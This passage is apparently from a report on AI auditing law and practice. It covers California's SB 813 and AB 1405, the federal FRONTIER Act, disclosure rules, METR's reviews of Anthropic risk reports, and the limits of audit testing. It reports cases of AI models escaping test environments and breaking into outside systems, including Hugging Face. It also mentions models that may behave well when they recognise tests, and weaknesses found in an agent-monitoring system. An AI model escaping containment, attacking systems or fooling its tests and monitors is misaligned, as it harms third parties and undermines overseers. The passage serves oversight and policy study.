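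### California: rules for auditors

California's SB 813 has changed so much that some summaries describe a body that is no longer in the bill. The digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show three designs. At first, the attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI models, and certification would have given developers some protection in lawsuits. Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, then replaced this with a state commission on AI standards. In August 2026 the bill dropped the commission too and gave its remaining work to an existing department, the Government Operations Agency.

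In the version an Assembly committee considered in July, the commission would have had seven members, including representatives of AI companies, an academic expert and the attorney general. It would have written two sets of standards, one for systems that comply with state law and a stricter one for systems that go well beyond what the law requires. State-approved private auditors, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), would have applied the stricter set.

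The California Chamber of Commerce opposed this version unless the legislature amended it. It argued that no seven people could know enough to judge technical standards for medicine, banking, transport, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI, while established standards organisations bring together thousands of specialists over many years. The Chamber also objected that the bill did not specify how the commission would adopt its standards, or whether they would be advisory or closer to law. If the standards affected what companies had to do, the Chamber wanted the usual public notice, comment and court review.

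The Alliance for Secure AI, a supporter, responded to the point about expertise by arguing that technical requirements written into a statute might be obsolete before they took effect. A standing commission, it said, could keep revising them with help from independent experts and leave auditors to apply them. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee was more sympathetic to the Chamber. In its analysis, the committee suggested giving the commission more staff, or working groups to draft each standard, and requiring final adoption to follow the state's normal rule-making procedure.

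The seven commissioners could have hired the expertise they lacked, as parliamentary committees do. But the complaint about procedure was sound, because a voluntary standard endorsed by the state can become compulsory in practice once customers and insurers ask for it.

The law that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 attempts much less, which partly settles the argument. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors apply to become IVOs, what qualifies them and when they lose their status. It must consider auditors' technical staff, handling of conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess, which may pay them at market rates. It must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This answers much of the objection about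 expertise. The law still does not specify a procedure for adopting the criteria, but less depends on them now that they apply to auditors rather than to AI systems.

The new law does not require any developer or deployer to hire an IVO. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework". Each IVO must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and changes in its funding, but the law does not require it to send them its findings on particular models.

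A companion law, AB 1405, regulates a wider group of auditors. According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that day only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered" audit. A covered audit assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a newspaper that tests a hiring tool for bias on its own account would not have to register. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* wrongly describes the law as a ban on all unregistered AI audits.

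Registration involves no examination. An auditor submits its contact details, its certifications and a description of its methods, pays a fee, and receives a number that it must show in its advertising. The rules on conduct are stricter. A registered auditor may not check its own earlier work for a client, and may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for the same matter at the client within the past year. Nobody may look for a job with a client while auditing it. The auditor must also report what it was unable to examine, which would at least prevent a narrow audit from passing as a complete one, but the law only requires it to give this report to the client. Accountants who follow their own profession's standards count as having met many of these rules.

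The agency can remove an auditor from the register, after giving it a chance to correct the fault, and can refer the case to the attorney general. It is uncertain how many firms will want to join. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) records the agency's estimate that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If fees from 50 firms had to cover the lower figure, each firm would pay $100,000 a year to do audits that these laws don't require anyone to buy.

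Even so, there are reasons to regulate auditors first. When the Chamber and other business groups opposed AB 1405 in 2025, they said the supply of AI auditors was "virtually non-existent" and that auditors lacked common standards. The Assembly committee concluded that the main obstacle to compulsory audits was the lack of rules about who may conduct them. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step towards a system with more required audits. Virginia has also ordered a study of how to license AI auditors, and Ohio has considered a bill on IVOs. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum predicted to MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". That would mean new laws rather than actual audits, because Illinois does not require its first audit until 2028.

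### The federal bills

The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft by two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would have required audits by approved auditors. CAISI, a testing institute without powers of its own, would have licensed and supervised the IVOs. Large frontier developers would have had to hire an IVO every six months to verify that they were complying with the law and to judge whether their safety measures were adequate. CAISI would have received the results and referred problems to the attorney general.

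The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July as part of the same framework. Under the bill, a new under secretary in the Commerce Department would license IVOs. The bill also provides for two kinds of check, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A large frontier developer, with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years, would need an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. Unlike Illinois, the under secretary would set minimum requirements for the safety framework. A very large developer, with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, would also have to retain a licensed IVO, which could see unredacted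 records at any time.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the IVO would judge the developer's safety measures acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This goes further than checking whether a company has kept its own promises, but it leaves the hardest judgment to a private firm. Suppose an IVO put the chance of an accident that kills 10,000 people at one in a thousand. It would have to weigh ten expected deaths against the model's possible benefits to medicine or the economy, and the bill has no rule for how much benefit would outweigh those deaths.

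The rules on losing a licence are better designed. The under secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it has verified turn out not to meet the criterion, unless the IVO shows that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. An IVO that stays silent to please a client would therefore risk its whole business. This deters IVOs only if the government finds out that a model was unsafe, and the government may learn this from the same IVO. The bill would also have the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, report every year on whether IVOs were still independent of the AI industry.

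An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk could not block the model itself, but would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a fresh finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day for each violation. Amodei wants a similar power, but his proposal would keep a model off the market until it passed its tests, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let a developer release a model without permission and require the Secretary to justify stopping it.

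CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports parts of the bill, including the compulsory independent audits. The House sent the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September. If it passes, states could not set their own rules for developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan's office names the Illinois Act among the laws the bill targets. The federal audits would begin a year after enactment, so Congress could cancel the first compulsory audits in Illinois before any auditor had started work.

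## What do transparency requirements achieve, and who checks that disclosures are true?

Until the first compulsory audits begin, American law on frontier models relies mainly on disclosure. Developers must publish what they know about the risks of their models and how they manage those risks, and lawmakers hope this requirement will make them more careful. For this to work, the developer has to release the information, somebody who understands it has to read it and be able to act on it, and the developer has to change its conduct as a result.

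### Where disclosure fails

In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford criticise what they call the transparency ideal, the belief that people who can see inside a system will be able to understand and govern it. They list ten limits of this ideal, which together affect every step from seeing to understanding to governing.

Suppose a new law requires the vendor in the benefits case to publish its documentation for the fraud score. The vendor could release 4,000 pages, with the error rate on page 3,100. Ananny and Crawford warn that an organisation can disclose so much that readers never find what matters. A shorter, more honest release might still be out of date within months, because the vendor keeps retraining the model.

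A claimant who does find the error rate may not know whether it is high. Ananny and Crawford object to leaving individuals to find, interpret and act on such information by themselves. Even if she understands the figure, she can do little about it, because she cannot apply to a different benefits agency. If the disclosing organisation has nothing to fear from exposure, Ananny and Crawford think repeated revelations may only make people cynical. If public pressure does build, the vendor can change the disclosure instead of the software, for example by defining "error" more narrowly the following year.

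Ananny and Crawford recommend looking across a system rather than inside it. In the benefits case, this would mean asking about the threshold of 80, the caseworker's thirty other files and the letter about "irregularities". A member of parliament can understand all of these without knowing anything about neural networks.

Disclosure can still be useful if claimants never read the documentation, because a vendor that expects even one journalist or rival vendor to read it may correct a fault before publishing. But this requires competent readers whom the vendor has some reason to fear, and a small supplier of benefits software may well have none.

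### What to disclose, and to whom

*Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools* (Hayes, van de Poel and Steen, 2022) defines something as transparent to a particular audience when that audience can access relevant, understandable information about it that is sufficient for their purpose. Disclosure does not guarantee this, because a company may publish information that nobody can use. Nor is disclosure always necessary, because outsiders may obtain useful information without the company's consent, as ProPublica did when it tested COMPAS.

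Under this definition, whether the benefits agency is transparent depends on the audience and the purpose. The agency could disclose four things.

| Subject of the disclosure | What the agency would release | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| The system | Training data, features, accuracy tests, perhaps the code | Auditors, researchers and specialist journalists, to look for faults |
| A single decision | The claimant's score, the main reasons for it and what the caseworker did with it | The claimant and a tribunal, to correct a mistake |
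| Outcomes | The 300 stopped payments, 240 of them to honest people | Voters and parliament, to decide whether the policy is worth having |
| Process | Who chose the threshold, what they tested and whom they consulted | Auditors and parliamentary committees, to find out who should answer |

An agency can give one of these audiences the information it needs and still leave the others without the information they need. The claimant cannot tell from the total of 240 whether she is included, and parliament cannot judge the policy from her file.

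Process is probably the easiest of the four for an agency to disclose, but it reveals little about how well the software works. In April 2024, Amsterdam's public register of algorithms included a system that estimated the risk that someone was illegally letting a home to tourists. Under "Performance", the city explained what type of model it used and how it had tried to avoid fitting the model too closely to old data, but not how often the model was right. Developers can follow every step of a careful process and still produce a machine-learning system that behaves badly, because the steps do not determine what the model learns.

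Publishing outcomes would fill that gap, but people also care about how an institution treats them. In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019), Lee and colleagues had groups use an algorithm to divide goods among their members. Participants did not think the algorithm was fairer after learning how it worked, but they did after being allowed to discuss and change the division, although 80 per cent of the groups left it as it was. They may have valued having a say, or they may have found by experimenting that they could not improve on the result.

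A recent proposal, value-based transparency, would have an organisation disclose which values it considered when designing a system and how far the finished system realises each of them. The disclosure would cover the whole decision process, including the staff who use the software and how people can object. A benefits agency, for example, might state that it had considered preventing fraud, protecting honest claimants and giving people a chance to be heard. It would then report that it catches 60 in every 100 cheats, wrongly stops 240 payments and gives claimants no hearing before stopping their money.

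Value-based transparency would make a disclosure more useful by giving citizens something they could disagree with, which a description of the model type does not. But it would not make the disclosure more trustworthy, because the agency would still choose the values and judge its own work. It could leave out the chance to be heard, or report that it had "largely" protected honest claimants.

### What California and New York require

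California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to large frontier developers, defined as in the Illinois Act. Each must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, protects its models from theft and manages the risks of using them internally. Each must also follow its framework and update it every year.

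When the company releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and states how far outside evaluators took part. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use, but the public does not see these summaries. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

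New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish safety frameworks but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's limit is $1 million per violation.

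Neither law requires an audit, but California prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general can sue over a false statement, but first has to learn that it is false. That information is most likely to come from an employee, and SB 53 protects safety staff who report serious dangers. Companies may redact what they publish on the same grounds as in Illinois, but they must keep the unredacted version for five years.

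*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment on how to put SB 53 into practice, explains the thinking behind this design. Lawmakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, and those who wait may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws. It lets companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and relies on public bodies to verify the companies' claims.

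After the law's first year, Singer and colleagues find more evidence of danger than of verification. Models exploited unknown software flaws and broke into outside databases, which had been only hypothetical risks before. They conclude that California still needs more capacity to evaluate models and must make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also leave basic questions open, including which companies the policy should cover, how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They still call the law a critical first step. Some contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the subject: one joined Anthropic, an adviser joined OpenAI, and another joined the California office that receives the reports.

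The concern about incidents may come partly from the law's wording. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident mostly by death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has already caused harm. If a model breaks into a stranger's database but injures nobody, the break-in may not count, even though officials would learn a lot from hearing about it.

The duty to follow a published framework also gives companies a reason to promise less, because they can be fined for breaking their promises. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, criticised Anthropic for writing a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its older safety policy. According to Calvin, the new document contains nothing binding about how the company uses its models internally. Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility. Wanting flexibility is reasonable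 while safety methods are changing, but as a result the state can enforce only the less demanding of the two documents.

### Auditing the disclosure

American carmakers have to disclose the fuel economy of their vehicles. As Cen and Alur describe, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) checks these figures, while a different agency checks whether cars meet federal safety standards. A car that burns a lot of fuel passes the EPA's check if its label is accurate. Similarly, an auditor of an AI developer's disclosure checks whether the developer has described its system and its risks properly, so a developer that candidly reports a dangerous model could pass.

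An auditor who only checks the disclosure doesn't need an agreed standard of safety, which is an advantage while no such standard exists. The auditor still has to check that the disclosure is complete and accurate, and that its reasoning supports its conclusion. A developer can fail any of these checks without meaning to deceive anyone.

Even developers find it hard to judge whether their own disclosures are complete. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found the three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but had left some transcripts out of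 the search. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, staff came across the omitted ones and found a fourth incident, from January. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

So the company corrected its disclosure because it expected an outside reader, before METR had reviewed the new material. This is good evidence that disclosure can work before any review takes place. The case also shows a weakness in reporting deadlines that run from when a company discovers an incident. Here, the deadline would not have started running until seven months after the incident happened.

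Disclosures can also be inaccurate without any intent to mislead. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity specialists, notes that the company revised an earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous requests. Anyone who had checked the earlier rating against the company's records at the time would probably have approved it.

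A disclosure may also misinterpret facts that it reports correctly. One of Calvin's criticisms is of a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", rather than as evidence that the models had bad goals. The company later retreated from the letter, and Amodei accepted that it could have handled the matter better. The configuration error was real, but it explains only how the models reached the internet, not why they attacked what they found there.

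METR has audited reasoning of this kind several times. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR staff read the redacted and unredacted drafts, received written answers and interviewed employees. A reviewer who compares the two drafts can tell the public whether the redactions hide anything that would change a reader's mind. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, it saw five passages that the company had removed from the public version, and assessed whether the report contained enough information and how rigorous its analysis was.

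A reviewer can reject an argument without rejecting its conclusion. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this claim. The risk might still have been very low, but the review showed readers that they should not believe so on the strength of that report.

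Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, doubts that there is much to verify yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are too general to confirm or disprove. For instance, a company may report good scores on tests of its model's behaviour when training has merely taught the model to do well on those tests. She would rather have outsiders investigate the main uncertainties themselves and publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists could form their own views and tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one.

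Cotra is right that a vague claim cannot fail an audit. But an auditor can report that a claim is vague, as METR in effect did in February. A law could also require developers to make claims specific enough to test.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The fullest public example of such an audit concerns a 186-page report that Anthropic published in August 2026, which covers the company's models up to July. One section deals with misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

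Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with several claims. The models probably cannot do much harm in secret, and the faults Anthropic knows about are unlikely to cause much harm. A severe, undetected fault that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". If a model did misbehave because of a known fault, or one that appears only in certain situations, the company's safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

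Anthropic's claim that unnoticed faults are "very unlikely" is an example of what a reviewer can check. The company offers four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, an examination of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Anthropic says each kind alone makes such a fault either "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them supports the stronger claim only if they would not all be wrong for the same reason. One possible shared reason is that models behave well when they recognise a test, and Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that its models may do this more often than it believes.

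METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, assessed Anthropic's account of its models without running new tests on them. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, which included material the public could not see, and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review, which makes it closer to a commissioned audit than to a third-party one. Anthropic did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing the company's comments.

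METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. Jurkovic and colleagues reached this view mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and training. This reasoning gets weaker with every release because it depends on the models' limits, while good safeguards might continue to work as models improve.

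The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" in the models, and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of all 186 public pages would have formed too favourable an impression, and could not have known this without access to the internal version.

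METR had much more access when it examined another section of the same report, on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic shared extensive internal data and the private report. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but it thought the models might already have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

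*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report on how much AI had sped up research. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording accurately reported the central estimate but did not disclose how close that estimate was to two or how uncertain it was.

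METR's greater access did not give the public more evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion to the November review, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

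Anthropic's reason is serious, because a detailed account of how a company doubled the speed of its research might help others do the same. But Cotra wants companies to learn from each other's published evidence about safety, because they find it very hard to share such details privately. Both positions make sense if evidence about safety can be separated from evidence about speed. In this assessment, the speed of research was itself the safety question, so the public had to rely on METR's judgement. Even METR said that some of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

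Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that readers of the company's report have to presume it does not omit the worst, and that Anthropic's trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested an external review but did not. METR's reviews took place because Anthropic agreed to them. The company has since announced that independent evaluators will get more access, and METR expects to work under different terms in future. Under SB 53, Anthropic could change those terms again, or publish its next risk report without any outside review, as long as it disclosed how far outside evaluators had taken part.

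## What can an audit establish about an opaque AI system?

METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report by reading documents. Another auditor might test a model without seeing any documents, or study its internal calculations. Each method produces a different kind of evidence, and an auditor who uses one kind to answer a question that needs another can reach a badly wrong conclusion.

### Procedures, behaviour and internals

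To audit an organisation's **procedures**, auditors read its policies, minutes, test records and incident reports, and interview its staff. In the benefits case, they would find out what the person who set the threshold knew about the error rate, and whether caseworkers have time to question a score. They could then judge whether the agency followed its own rules and whether those rules were adequate. They could not conclude that the score is accurate, because an agency can follow adequate rules and still buy inaccurate software.

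To audit a system's **behaviour**, auditors feed the system inputs and record what it does. They could run the fraud score on old cases with known outcomes and count the mistakes, or change the surname in a claimant's file and see whether the score moves. The results hold whatever goes on inside the model, but only for cases like the ones the auditors tried. Cen and Alur value this evidence because it definitely comes from the system. They accept that auditors cannot learn from it what the developer intended or whether the developer followed good practice.

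A model's **internals** are its weights and its activations, the intermediate values it calculates on the way to an answer. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) illustrates their use with sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to pander to its users' opinions. An auditor could pose as a conservative in some conversations and a liberal in others, and compare the answers. With access to the internals, the auditor could instead check whether the activations differ according to the user's politics. If they don't, the model has no obvious way to adapt its answers to the user's politics, even in conversations that nobody tested. But the auditor may have missed a difference, because the tools for reading activations are still imperfect.

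*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) divides the work differently, into audits of governance, security and the model. It also separates designing an audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. Different bodies can take different steps, so a regulator could design a test of the fraud score, pay a private firm to run it and judge the results itself. Stein and colleagues compared nine regulated industries and recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most sensitive tests of advanced models, and leave most governance and security audits to private firms under public supervision. Their comparison describes who audits each industry but does not measure how well the audits work.

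An auditor can assess part of a company's operations correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company as a whole. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this an abstraction error. For example, an auditor may test a company's public chatbot thoroughly while the company's engineers use a more capable model with fewer safeguards. Or the company may protect its public service well but store the model's weights carelessly, so that a thief could run a copy without any safeguards. In the benefits case, an auditor would make the same mistake by certifying the score without examining how caseworkers use it.

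### What each level of access adds

Casper and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access.

| Access | What the auditor receives | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to the auditor's own queries | Error rates and examples of failure |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability the model gave each word | More precise measurements and better-aimed attacks |
| White-box | Weights and activations, and the ability to retrain the model | Stronger attacks, hidden abilities and the study of internals |
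| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results | The causes of faults, and gaps in the developer's testing |

An auditor with only black-box access has to guess which inputs will make a model fail, while one with white-box access can often calculate which change to an input would push the model furthest towards a failure. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a little further training can undo this, so an auditor who can retrain a model learns what someone who stole it could make it do. An auditor who can inspect the training data can find the source of a problem. Researchers who examined widely used datasets found hateful material and child abuse content that others had overlooked.

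Developers resist deeper access because they fear leaks. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can work in secure rooms on the developer's premises, as international inspectors do at nuclear plants, or analyse the weights over a remote connection without copying them.

Cen and Alur agree that queries alone are sometimes not enough, but they would make black-box access the minimum and often require much less than full access. Black-box tests reveal few trade secrets, and an auditor can use the same test on many systems and repeat it easily after each update. Audits that depend on the details of one company's training process would be hard to carry out across an industry.

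How much access an auditor needs seems to depend on what the auditor wants to know. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained neural networks to act as auditors on three tasks. They varied how much of the audited model each auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was. They scored two of the tasks on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

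One task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups on average. More queries and larger auditors improved the estimates. Seeing inside the model helped very little, which makes sense because the answer depends only on the model's outputs.

In another task, the developer sometimes cheated by passing off the model's response to one case as its response to another. The vendor of the fraud score could do this by giving the regulator a different claimant's score. Auditors that saw only yes-or-no answers averaged about 0.5 however many queries they made, while those with full access to the model's internal layers averaged about 0.7.

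The last task was to detect lies by four large language models. Auditors that saw one internal layer and 100 conversations scored 0.92, slightly better than those that saw 3,000 conversations but no internal layers. But when Goyal and colleagues tested the best-equipped auditors on kinds of lie that were not in their training data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. A lie detector's almost perfect score may therefore not hold for kinds of lie it was not trained on.

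The models in the first two tasks were tiny, so the exact figures will not apply to frontier systems. Still, the results suggest that a regulator could measure the fraud score's error rate with queries alone if it trusted the vendor to answer them honestly, and that it would otherwise need to see much more.

### The access auditors actually get

Most outside evaluators of frontier models can still do little more than query them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators often get days rather than weeks. The safety lab Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models asks developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Charnock,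 Tlaie and colleagues propose describing access to the model, information about it and time separately, so that a developer could not advertise full access to the weights if it had allowed only three days to study them.

Regulators who investigate after an incident may see even less. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), an outside regulator typically starts with only inputs, outputs and other externally observable evidence, and needs the cooperation of whoever holds the model to get more access. More access would still leave some blind spots. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that internal teams have the deepest technical access, but outside researchers and users often notice behaviour that never appears in controlled tests.

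Developers have recently begun to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two cases. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. Querying a public chatbot would not have revealed them, because the monitoring system is not part of the chatbot.

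The second case was an investigation at OpenAI in July and August, after the company's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days in OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues note that the researchers were limited to seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information from their report. The researchers also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

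The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised evaluators access similar to that of employees. Access to staff may be the most useful part. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about thirty AI companies, believes that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need people who can explain the documents (quoted in Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*).

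### Four levels of assurance

A reader who sees that a company passed an audit needs to know how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe this. The levels measure how confident an auditor can be in a finding, so an audit could establish with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
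|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries, some internal documents, key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that are hard to bring out; undisclosed systems; concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal records, interviews across departments | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
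| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that no inspector has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

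The most important step is from AAL-1 to AAL-2. At AAL-1, auditors mostly take the company's word for what they cannot check in a few weeks. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves. For example, they repeat some of the company's tests and check that the model they examine is the one the public uses. They still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026, they thought the two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, were not yet feasible, but that with enough investment AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. They stress that their dates and costs are very uncertain. Several contributors work for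 organisations that carry out such assessments and would gain from more demand.

The word "audit" covers all four levels, so distinguishing them is useful even if the forecasts are wrong. Illinois will require auditors to explain their methods, and those explanations should let readers estimate how much assurance an audit provides.

### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose an auditor sends a model 3,000 dangerous requests and it refuses them all. The model may still fail sometimes, and a short calculation gives a limit on how often. If it fails at a rate *p* and the tests are independent, the chance that it passes all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

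(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

For 3,000 tests, the bound is 3/3,000, or one failure per thousand uses. If people use the model a billion times, a million failures would still be consistent with a perfect test result. The true number might be far lower, or even zero, but the tests do not show that. To lower the bound to one failure per billion uses, the auditor would need three billion tests without a failure.

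The same number of tests is more than enough to measure common errors. The fraud score wrongly stops payments to 240 of 9,900 honest claimants, or about 2.4 per cent. An auditor who tested it on 3,000 honest claimants would expect about 73 mistakes, enough to estimate the error rate to within roughly half a percentage point. Tests are therefore much better at measuring common unfair errors than at ruling out rare disasters.

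The burden of proof also matters when failures are rare. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts from a presumption and rejects it only if the evidence is strong enough. Suppose the law allows at most one failure in a million uses. If the auditor presumes that the model meets this limit, 3,000 tests without a failure give no reason to reject that presumption, and the model passes. If the auditor presumes that the model doesn't meet the limit, the developer has to prove that it does. The same 3,000 tests are then almost no evidence, because a model that failed exactly once in a million uses would pass all of them 99.7 per cent of the time. Whether the model is approved therefore depends on the presumption, which lawmakers have to choose.

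All these figures assume that the tests are a random sample of real use, which they almost never are. People who want a model to misbehave rephrase their request until it works, then share the wording, so a prompt that nobody would find by chance can become common within a day. Ordinary use changes too: if a large factory closes, the fraud score will suddenly be applied to thousands of claimants who are unlike those in the old files.

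The tests may not be independent of one another either. If one team writes all 3,000 requests, many will resemble each other, and the model may pass them all for the same reason. Auditors sometimes make the opposite error by choosing unusually hard cases, which can exaggerate how often a model fails in ordinary use.

More tests of the same kind do not solve this problem, because they tighten the bound only for cases like those already tested. Casper and colleagues point out more generally that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. This is their strongest argument for examining a system's internals, although nobody can yet explain a large model fully enough to provide such a guarantee.

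### Updates, rehearsed tests and models that recognise them

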